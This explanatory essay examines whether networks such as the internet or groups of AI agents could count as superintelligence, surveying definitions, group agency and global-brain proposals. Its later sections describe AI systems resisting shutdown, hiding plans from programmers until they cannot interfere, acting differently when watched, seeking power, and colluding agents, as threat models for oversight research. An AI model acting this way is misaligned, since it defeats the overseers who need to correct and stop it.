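# Whether large networked computer systems can count as superintelligence

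## What superintelligence means and whether a network can have it

Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across almost all intellectual tasks. The word comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because several AI companies are trying to build such a system and many people fear losing control of it. Some computer systems are already larger than any single machine or organisation. The internet links billions of devices, Bitcoin runs on specialised machines all over the world, and automated programs trade with one another faster than any person can follow. Few people call these networks superintelligent, or fear them the way they fear advanced AI. Whether those people are right depends partly on what makes a system dangerous, but first on what "superintelligence" means, and people who use the word don't agree on that.

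*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives two estimates of the human brain's computing power. Counting every signal between neurons gives about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, while a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, scaled up from the retina, gives only 10<sup>14</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. One project of the time hoped to reach 10<sup>13</sup> by splitting work among the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, which would run it whenever the screen saver came on. A million volunteers at the same rate would have matched Moravec's figure. Single supercomputers have since passed 10<sup>18</sup>.

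Networks have long been able to out-compute any person, but the pool of computers running screen savers could not have given anyone advice. Bostrom's short answer was that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and the definitions of superintelligence give a fuller answer.

### One mind or many

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with other people. He left open how it would be implemented. It could be a digital computer, "an ensemble of networked computers" or living brain tissue in a dish, so a network could qualify. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already suggested in 1993 that a large network might one day wake up.

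But Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, both because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community") and because he held that they are not intellects. The conversation example is fairly weak, since a company could mostly close that gap by putting a well-briefed spokesperson, or now a chatbot, on the phone. Being an intellect is a tougher requirement, but it is also harder to apply. It seems to call for some kind of unity, one mind that holds the knowledge and does the thinking, and the definition includes no test for that. The screen savers clearly fail this requirement and a building full of linked chips running one AI model probably meets it, but many possible systems fall between the two.

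Sixteen years later, Bostrom included collectives. His book *Superintelligence* still uses the word "intellect" in its general definition, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes, but its chapter *Forms of Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example is a software copy of a brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would need only seconds to get through a book and could finish a doctoral thesis between lunch and dinner. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, exceeding human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds "that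 of any current cognitive system".

Outperforming "any current cognitive system" is a very high bar. Firms, countries and even humankind as a whole are collective intelligences in Bostrom's sense, and they do things that no individual can. None of them is a collective superintelligence, because a collective superintelligence has to far outperform all of them. A 50% rise in world population would not be enough, and neither would a better conference format for scholars. MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population, would be enough. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Bostrom counts MegaEarth as a "loosely integrated" collective superintelligence even if its inhabitants do not merge into one mind, which greatly weakens his earlier objection that a community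 is not an intellect.

This bar is a bit odd. A single mind has to outdo people, while a collective has to outdo every other collective, so an organisation can tower over every person alive and still miss, just because other organisations exist. It also moves with time. Bostrom ties it to the early twenty-first century and concedes that by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the world had at most a thousandth of its present population, humanity might already come close. Still, there is a decent reason for setting it there. People want the word for something that has not happened yet, and a definition that took in present-day humankind would be no use for that. (Writers who argue that firms already qualify are working with a lower bar.)

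Bostrom's definition requires a collective superintelligence to be made up of "smaller intellects." A router that only passes on packets is not an intellect, and neither is a chip that only repeats one calculation. A network of a billion such devices is therefore not a collective superintelligence under this definition, unless the people who use the network count as parts of it.

Distance also makes it harder for a worldwide network to be one tightly knit mind. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less. Bostrom calculates that a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for any two parts of it to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. With signals at the speed of light, the same limit allows a system the size of a dwarf planet, but the Earth is bigger than that. A message to the far side of the globe and back travels about 40,000 kilometres along the surface,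 which takes more than 130 milliseconds even at the speed of light. By this measure a data centre can be far more closely connected than a brain, but the internet cannot. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a phone call across the world would seem to take as long as a flight does to us. Bostrom expects that very fast minds with a lot to discuss would move into the same building.

### Google DeepMind's version

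The most detailed recent definition comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not count as superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

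They also put rough numbers on "large". A superintelligence reliably does better than tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, that means beating 200,000 years of human work within a year, on almost any problem.

The human experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with no limit, they could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the tools of 2010 would not be enough to build one. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against this test, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

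Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, that is, running copies of an AI model that interact with the world in parallel. This is the part of their definition that matters for networks. They chose groups of experts as the standard of comparison so that they would not have to say where an individual ends and a collective begins, which is a sensible way to avoid the problem with "intellect". Their definition also largely rules out firms, because the comparison group is already about as large as a big corporation, and no corporation far outperforms organisations of its own size at everything.

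They concede, though, that a system that performed at the level of a human expert across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably" also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their superintelligence proper. That seems right, because no person is an expert in law, surgery, plumbing design and Sanskrit all at once. This level would also be much easier for a group of AI agents to reach, since each agent could cover a different field.

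Campaigners and lawmakers set even lower bars. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, is about AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, with no mention of groups of experts. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the US legislators Sanders and Casar set the bar at an AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their bill could cover a system that falls far short of Google DeepMind's bar. Anyone who asks whether a network is superintelligent has to say which definition they mean, and quite a few disagreements probably arise because people don't.

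### A measure that rewards breadth

All these definitions share a demand for breadth, and there is a formula that shows what the demand does to a large but narrow system. It comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*; both are also among the writers of the Google DeepMind report, which uses the formula as its background picture of intelligence. They begin with a definition in words: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions in the light of what it knows. In symbols:

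$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more.

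Suppose there were only two tasks, a simple one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, and a more complex one with K = 3 and weight 1/8. A specialist network does the complex task perfectly but cannot do the simple one at all. A generalist is decent at both.

| System | Simple task (weight 1/4) | Complex task (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist network | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| The same network with 1,000 times the machines | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
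| Generalist on one computer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The generalist scores much higher than the specialist, and would also beat a specialist in the simple task, which would score 0.25. The thousandfold expansion doesn't change the specialist's overall score, because the specialist already had the maximum score on the only task it can do and the formula has no term for the number of machines. Adding machines raises the overall score only if it raises V on some task.

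Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it very low, below a crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats it. The crude program ranks higher because it learns at least something in a great many environments. They also ask whether a library or the internet would be intelligent under an old psychological definition that equated intelligence partly with the possession of knowledge. They answer that information is just data unless something can use it effectively for a range of purposes.

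The measure has weaknesses. No computer can calculate K exactly, so researchers can only approximate a network's score from a sample of tasks. The weights also depend somewhat on which machine runs the programs. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. But none of these weaknesses makes size alone count toward a network's score, because the sum leaves out the number of machines whatever the weights are.

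A harder question is whether a network can have a score at all. The formula applies to a system that takes in observations and sends out actions to achieve goals, as a chess computer does. It is much less clear what the observations, actions and rewards of the internet as a whole would be.

### Work that divides and work that does not

A larger network may lack breadth, and there is also a limit to how much extra members can help it, even when every member is clever. A hundred bakers with a hundred ovens can make a hundred loaves in the time one baker needs for one, but they cannot make a single loaf in a hundredth of that time. Someone has to mix the dough before it can rise, and it has to rise before it goes into the oven. Baking many loaves is a parallel task, which workers can split up and do at once, but baking one loaf is mostly a serial task, where the steps have to happen in order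 and extra workers help little.

In his 2014 chapter on the forms of superintelligence, Bostrom argues that, all else equal, a speed superintelligence is best at long chains of steps, and a collective one is best at problems that split into parts people can solve and check separately. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. Some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy may also have so many interlocking parts that no one can verify a part on its own. If so, a loosely connected collective of any size could not solve some problems unless it first made itself smarter. This is speculation, as he more or less admits, but the general pattern also shows up in experiments.

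Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with small teams of them. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that can take actions, such as searching the web or executing code, over many steps. On a set of financial research tasks, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. This work divided well. One agent covered news and regulation, another covered company filings, a third covered the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their results. On a planning game about crafting objects, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see,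 so only the third member did anything necessary.

Kim and colleagues found these losses when teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computing to use. The result shows that splitting a fixed budget hurts performance on serial work, but it doesn't show that adding agents with their own budgets would. The study also used models from 2025, and *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that agents who communicate keep improving after the gains from separate agents have mostly levelled off. Communication is essential in any case. Even under the modest definition of collective intelligence in *Superminds Test* (2026), which only requires a group to outperform its best member, a million agents that never read each other's output do not qualify.

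### The hardware is left open

None of these definitions restricts what a superintelligence can run on. Bostrom allowed networked computers in 1998 and loose collectives in 2014. Legg and Hutter put no limits on an agent's internal workings, so even a person pressing buttons on a keyboard could be the agent. Genewein and colleagues point out that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, and they think a superintelligence might be spread over millions of copies. The leading AI models already run on many linked chips, so an artificial superintelligence would very likely be a network in the engineering sense.

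Whether a system is a network therefore does not determine whether it is superintelligent. A million home computers trying out keys to break a code are not superintelligent, because code-breaking is all they do. If the same computers ran software that could learn and reason about almost any subject, and the links between them were fast enough to support it, they would be a serious candidate for superintelligence.

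## What makes a capable system dangerous rather than merely large

A million home computers that can only break codes could do serious damage if one of the codes protected a bank. But they would do it on someone's orders, and they would stop once their owners switched them off. People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about a system that pursues goals people don't share, and does so well enough to get past anyone who tries to interfere.

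How much a system computes, how well it solves problems and whether its goals conflict with ours are separate matters. A weather simulation can fill a supercomputer for hours and has no goals. A chess program on a phone uses a tiny fraction of that computing and plays better than any grandmaster. A rat in a granary has goals that conflict with the farmer's, but rats aren't capable enough to take control of agriculture.

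The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes dangerous AI in terms of its abilities, without mentioning the amount of computing. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats his description as representative. The systems he describes outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what they would gain from power over people. A system with these abilities could still share our goals, so it is dangerous only if its goals also conflict with ours.

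The usual reasons for not fearing the internet or Bitcoin are that such networks have no general ability, no common goal and no model of their own situation, and that they depend on people who can switch parts of them off. Each of these is a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong. A network might solve a kind of problem that nobody built it for. Its parts might compensate for one another's failures to maintain a result that no operator asked for, or behave differently when a shutdown is coming. The claim about switching off is probably the weakest, because people who can unplug any one machine may still be unable to stop the whole network.

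All four claims were easier to defend when networks consisted of simple devices. An AI agent can write code, answer legal questions and state correctly that it is a program running on a company's servers. Each part of a network of such agents has some general ability and some knowledge of its situation, so it is no longer obvious that the whole network has neither.

### Arbital's list

Arbital was a reference site planned as a successor to Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. The forum LessWrong has since taken over its pages, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote much of Arbital's best material between about 2015 and 2017. They wrote about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

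Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that might make an AI system powerful enough to need special safety measures or to change the course of events. It gives no exact cut-off and does not define intelligence. Whether a philosopher would call a program intelligent matters little if the program is building a shell of solar collectors around the sun.

For example, a machine can resist being switched off only if it knows that it is a computer, that it has an off switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved once it is off. It must also be able to work backwards from a goal to actions in the outside world. A machine that lacks either this knowledge or this planning ability will not resist, however many processors it has.

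Arbital calls choosing actions by their predicted results consequentialism, a word philosophers also use for a theory of ethics. Many narrow programs do this. A chess program predicts the consequences of its moves, but only on the board. People can plan across fields. In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which rents a car to fetch milk from the supermarket. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. A system that plans across fields is more dangerous because it can find ways to reach its goal that nobody thought to block, and when people block one, it can look for the next best. It may well seek money, computing power and ways to stay switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

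Some systems only look as if they plan. Natural selection produced webs that catch flies without forecasting anything, because spiders with better webs left more offspring. A planner can adjust as soon as it notices that conditions have changed, but natural selection did not immediately adjust when people started using birth control. A network could also look purposeful without planning, and a sudden change of conditions is a good way to test whether it plans. A network that does not plan could still be harmful, as are some parasites that natural selection has produced.

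Strategic awareness is a system's knowledge of its own situation. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* lists examples of such knowledge, including that the system is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals, and that the outside world can affect its own goals. Once a planning system knows these things, it can start to plan how to avoid being shut down. The article describes the machine-learning programs of its day as nowhere near this. Present-day chatbots can recite most of these facts, but how much they use this knowledge is an open question.

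A system that can also model people might work out that its programmers would stop it if they knew what it was going to do. It would then have a reason to hide its plans, or to behave as they expect until they can no longer interfere. This is dangerous mainly because it spoils the evidence that people rely on to oversee the system. (Firms get these abilities ready-made from the people in them, as Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out.)

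Unpredictability is harder to use as a sign of danger, because many harmless things are unpredictable. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyzes a simplified pinball table with three round disks. An atom-sized error in the ball's position grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces, so nobody can predict the game beyond that point, however hard they think.

The chess computer Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict, since anyone who could foresee them all could have played as well as it did. But it was easy to predict that it would usually win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. On any one turn the two are equally hard to predict, but a surprising move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage you missed, while a surprising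 move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The worrying systems are those whose actions surprise people but consistently lead to the same result.

In the extreme case, people might not recognise a good plan even after seeing it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who could understand cooling a house with river water but would lack the physics to see why the machine would work. Reviewers in that position could do little to vet an AI system's plans.

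Self-improvement matters because it can make what people have learned about a system out of date. A program that is good at programming might improve itself, or it might gain a lot from running on more hardware. Abilities it lacked during testing could then appear faster than people can respond. If each improvement led to a bigger one, the system might reach superintelligence quickly.

### When many parts act as one

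Arbital's list takes for granted that there is one agent to examine. With a network, that is the first thing to find out.

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are (roughly, beliefs), states that represent how it would like them to be (goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of the goals and in line with the beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three. So can a firm or a state, which makes it a group agent: a collection organised so that it makes sense to credit the whole with beliefs and goals of its own. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify. Neither do workers on strike, even though they coordinate and share an aim, because we can explain what they do perfectly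 well by looking at the individuals. (The union might be another matter.)

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why we can't simply say that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. In one example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

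| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. The court can decide by the votes on the premises, which makes the defendant liable, or by the vote on the conclusion, which makes the defendant not liable. Either way, it has to overrule a majority on at least one question to be consistent.

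List and Pettit prove that no procedure that accepts any rational set of views from each member, counts all members equally and applies the same rule to every question can guarantee that the group's views will be both complete and consistent.

In another of their examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each of them rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so if they decide by voting on each premise separately, the company will make a sacrifice that every owner opposes. Similarly, checking each agent in an AI network separately might not reveal what the group will do.

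Some philosophers deny that such groups are agents in their own right, because members who can foresee the result of a vote may vote strategically. If the verdict follows from the votes on the premises, Judge 1 can get the defendant off by voting against the contract premise too. What Judge 1 wanted then explains the verdict, and we miss this if we talk about what "the court" believed. This objection seems right for some groups, but it doesn't settle the matter for all of them, so we have to look at how each group behaves.

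Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, have turned this into a formal criterion. Roughly, a group is one agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does, even when someone interferes with it. The check has four steps:

1. Describe the parts in a detailed causal model: what each part does, what that affects, and how each part's policy (its rule for choosing actions) responds to changes elsewhere.
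2. Describe the group in a simpler model with a single decision-maker, and specify how to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one.
3. Compare the two models under every intervention that has a translation. They must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
4. Check that the single decision-maker is an agent. There must be some way of scoring outcomes such that its policy is always one that a rational agent with those scores could choose. Its behaviour must also change in at least some circumstances. Otherwise a stone would count, since a stone does a perfect job of maximising a score that never varies.

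In slightly simplified notation, step 3 requires

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big)$$

where V and V* are the variables of the two models, y is an intervention on the parts, τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic program, a common design for software that learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and its only objective is to get high marks from the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is accuracy. Neither has reward as its objective, but they prove that when there is only a single decision, the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximises reward. The pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, even though a standard analysis of the two halves finds no such incentive in either.

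A group can share a goal without being one agent. Suppose two agents get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would pick A twice. Two separate agents can get stuck on B, because neither gains by switching alone. They count as one agent if each takes into account how the other would respond to a switch.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on how much to pollute. They changed what the citizens wanted, then compared how well a model that treats countries as agents predicted the new pollution levels against a baseline forecast of no change. Under median voting, where the middle preference wins, the model's error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's. Under a scheme that uses payments to encourage honest voting, it was 95.0% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen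 decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. That citizen can be treated as the country's agent on any single draw, but each draw picks a different citizen. The citizens were the same under all three rules, so whether a country acted as one agent depended on its voting rule.

Another result can rule out agency. If every part follows a policy that stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, and the simple model keeps all the information that the parts act on, then the group is an agent only in the trivial sense that a stone is.

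The criterion is hard to use on a real network. It requires a causal model of the parts and knowledge of how they respond to interference, which nobody has for the internet. It describes systems that have settled into a stable pattern and leaves out how they learn. The answer can also depend on what one counts as rational, as the game with A and B shows. The paper suggests applying the criterion to groups of AI agents, for instance to check whether two AI systems that should be arguing against each other are colluding, but it does not test this.

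### Six tests

The six tests below are this report's own synthesis, drawn mostly from Arbital, List and Pettit, and Jørgensen and colleagues. Each test has a sign that an outside observer could look for.

| Test | Worrying sign |
|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | The system regularly solves many unrelated kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody prepared it for |
| Unity | Treating the whole as one agent correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with a part |
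| Goals of its own | It keeps steering toward the same result when people block the usual route, even against the wishes of its owners and users |
| Understanding of its situation | It acts differently when it has evidence that people are watching it or about to shut it down |
| Speed | It can do serious harm before people can notice and respond |
| Whether people can stop it | A real attempt to stop all of it fails, or would cost so much that nobody makes one |

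Judging a network's breadth requires separating its abilities from those of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest watching for groups of AI agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They also suggest looking for stable, tightly connected clusters of agents, which are relevant to whether the network has unity. They warn that a network could gain general ability gradually and that people might not recognise it at once.

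Whether a system acts as one is a separate question from whether it has goals of its own. An orchestra acts as one, but it plays a programme that someone else chose. Shoppers at a sale all have goals, but they don't act as one.

A system can also be hard to stop in two different ways. It might resist being shut down, which takes goals and some understanding of its situation, or it might do nothing to protect itself but supply something people can't go without. A shutdown drill would help to tell these cases apart, though few people would be willing to run one on a power grid.

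Two items on Arbital's list, unpredictability and self-improvement, are not among the tests. Unpredictability is too common to be a very useful sign, as the pinball table shows. Self-improvement mostly changes the results of the tests, so it is a reason to repeat them often.

### Catastrophe without a plan

Several writers argue that a catastrophe would not need a unified system with its own goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that the risk need not depend on hostility or intent to harm people. A single action with large consequences could start a process that continues without further AI involvement. The paper also finds no universal threshold of ability above which a useful system becomes a threat to humanity's survival.

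*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower route, in which AI spreads through society and people permanently lose their influence, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any attempt to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event. In its scenario, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities, without any human or machine having to plan it.

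Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, but the objection is basically correct. A network with no unity and no goals can still hurt people by accident, through criminal use, or through interactions among its parts. The test of whether people can stop the network covers some of these cases, since an economy might come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off.

Still, unity and goals greatly affect how people have to deal with a danger. A network that has neither will not, as a whole, plan against anyone or look for gaps in the safety measures. If engineers fix a fault in it, the fix will normally hold until conditions change. They can't count on that with a system that has its own goals and understands its situation, because it may look for a way around the fix.

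If a system understands its situation and can model people, it may have hidden the signs of its goals, so finding no signs is weak evidence that it has no goals. This is a concern for a network of AI agents, but hardly for a network of routers. Even if a whole network is correctly judged safe, its members may not be. The internet could fail every test for being an agent and still carry an AI system that passes them all.

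## The internet and the idea that it could wake up

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written when the World Wide Web had only a few hundred sites, lists four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than ours. One is that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up. The others are that computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, that biologists might find ways to improve the human brain, and that people might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination would count as superhuman.

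Vinge counted the internet's millions of human users among its working parts. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one, because the hardest problems are already solved in people. Of the amplification projects he listed, he thought the internet was moving fastest. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence of any kind arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He mostly offered analogies, comparing the internet to the biosphere seen as a giant data processor, and left it to others to explain how a network that carries messages might start to think.

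### Turning links into thought

The most concrete early proposal came from Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*. In a brain, connections between neurons that are often active together grow stronger. Heylighen and Bollen wanted web links to grow stronger each time someone followed them and fade if nobody did. If many readers went from page A to page B and then to page C, the Web would also add a direct link from A to C on trial. In a small experiment, they started with a web of randomly connected words, and users' choices gradually turned it into a network that linked words with related meanings.

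That would give the Web a memory that learns. For thinking, they proposed spreading activation, in which a search starts at a few pages and flows outward along the links:

$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i$$

Here a<sub>j</sub> is the activation that reaches page j, a<sub>i</sub> is the activation of a page that links to it, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the link. Their example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" will miss an article about animals that like to touch glass, because it contains none of them. Suppose each of the three words starts with an activation of 1, and links of strength 0.6 connect "dog" to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass". If each of these second words has a link of strength 0.5 to the article, the article receives 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. An article on animal diets, linked only to "animal", gets 0.3.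 Small programs called agents would carry out such searches across the Web, and later versions might discover new rules, such as that mirror-licking is a symptom of some disease.

Much of this now exists, but the learning happens in programs attached to the network, not in the Web itself. A hyperlink doesn't get stronger when people click it. Search engines and online shops do learn from clicks, but on their owners' computers. A chatbot can answer the question about the dog because a company trained it on a vast amount of text.

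In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the mid-1990s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compared the Web's hardware with that of a purpose-built machine. Chips at the time doubled in speed about every eighteen months, so if a laboratory spent three years wiring 100,000 of the best chips into one machine, the result would equal only 25,000 of the best chips on sale when it was finished. The Web avoids this problem because people keep replacing their computers. A web page that carried a small program could act as a neuron, or better, as a cluster of neurons, and the links could act as synapses.

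Goertzel recognised that a crowd of clever programs would also need clever organisation, just as pieces of cortex connected at random would not make a working brain. He pictured a mind as a community of "magicians", each of which can transform other magicians into new ones. Eventually the whole community would settle into a pattern with memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any single part. He conceded that no one had definitively tested this model.

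In *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel (2001) described software meant to start the internet's awakening. He wrote that the internet already had all the computing power it needed, but that people lacked the technical understanding to make it happen. The internet has since gained an enormous amount of computing power without waking up, so he was probably right that power was not the obstacle.

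Heylighen's later historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, uses the name "global brain" for the network of people together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. This network can certainly solve problems and discover new ideas, but it is less clear how much of this ability is new, since people did both before they had computers.

### Bostrom's missing ingredient

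According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the internet as one of the networks of people that might become superintelligent as they find better ways to communicate, pool information and avoid bureaucratic failures. The internet would connect a loosely integrated collective, a bit like the one on his hypothetical MegaEarth. One member of the reading group doubted that organisations could get much smarter than they already are. Another answered that there is no upper limit to how intelligent a team of people with better and better AI could become, and a third pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

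Bostrom also asks whether the internet could become a "virtual skull" that houses a unified intellect. He finds it at least conceivable that a network could have abundant computing power and everything else needed for explosive growth except one ingredient, and that it could "blaze up with superintelligence" once it got that ingredient.

The missing ingredient would have to be software, because the network in this scenario already has computing power, data and connections. The software would need to learn and reason about almost any subject, and to work well despite the delays between distant machines. Most of those machines belong to people who haven't agreed to run it, so it would also need their permission or the ability to break in. For growth to be explosive, it would have to use the extra computing power to improve itself.

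A sufficiently advanced AI system could meet that description, but it would then be a bit misleading to say that the internet had woken up, because the intelligence would belong to the AI system running on it. The internet itself would wake up only if the ingredient were a way of organising the parts it already has, as Goertzel hoped, and nobody has found one.

Companies have been connecting general-purpose AI models to the internet for several years, but the world's phones and routers have not become parts of those models' minds. The models run mostly in data centres, on specialised chips with very fast links between them, and scattered home devices would add little. That could change if AI systems learn to use slow and unreliable hardware well.

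### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, puts AI into the network from the start. The networks she has in mind consist of AI systems, their users, cloud platforms, and connected devices such as cars and cameras. She doesn't claim that the whole internet will become one mind. She expects one or more global brains, which might grow out of a single company's services. Her argument has four premises:

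1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, and it includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. It is also a complex adaptive system, which means that its parts adapt to one another and produce behaviour that nobody planned, as happens in an economy.
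3. People become nodes in this system, receiving information from it and sending information back.
4. If the first three premises hold, these people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that people who connect themselves in this way become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She is unsure about the second, but in January 2025 she expected it to come true within five to ten years if it hadn't already.

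The first premise is true largely because the term "hyperintelligent" is so broad. It covers superintelligences, but also what Schneider calls savants, which far surpass people in some ways and have serious deficits in others. The chatbots of 2024 qualified as savants, since they could write ten pages in seconds but also made up facts. So her conclusion could come true without any superintelligence.

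The second premise is harder to judge. By Schneider's working definition, a global brain draws on a large amount of internet content and has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory, prediction and face recognition. It must also either pursue its own goals or be controlled by an organisation, in which case she calls it "leashed in". Google's search engine, email, maps and AI models, together with their users, arguably meet this definition already, so Schneider may be too cautious here. But a leashed global brain of this sort is much like a large technology company with good AI.

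An autonomous global brain would be much more alarming, but the evidence for one is thin. Schneider cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players learned to stockpile objects in a game of hide-and-seek, and an early Microsoft chatbot that told a reporter it wanted to hack into computers. Both cases show that AI systems can surprise the people who build them, but neither involved a worldwide network that formed its own goals. She adds that governments may have secret systems that would qualify, but that possibility is hardly evidence that such systems exist.

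She is more convincing when she asks who would control such a network, which would be a problem whether or not it counted as a brain. A company can correct its own chatbot, but no company or government has authority over everything that happens when competing AI services interact. One app can also send data to several networks at once, so even specialists may struggle to tell where one system ends and another begins.

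A video app shows that the third premise is true in at least a weak sense. The app picks each clip based on how long someone watched earlier ones, and those clips affect what the person wants to watch. But a baker and a regular customer also adjust to each other without the customer becoming part of the bakery.

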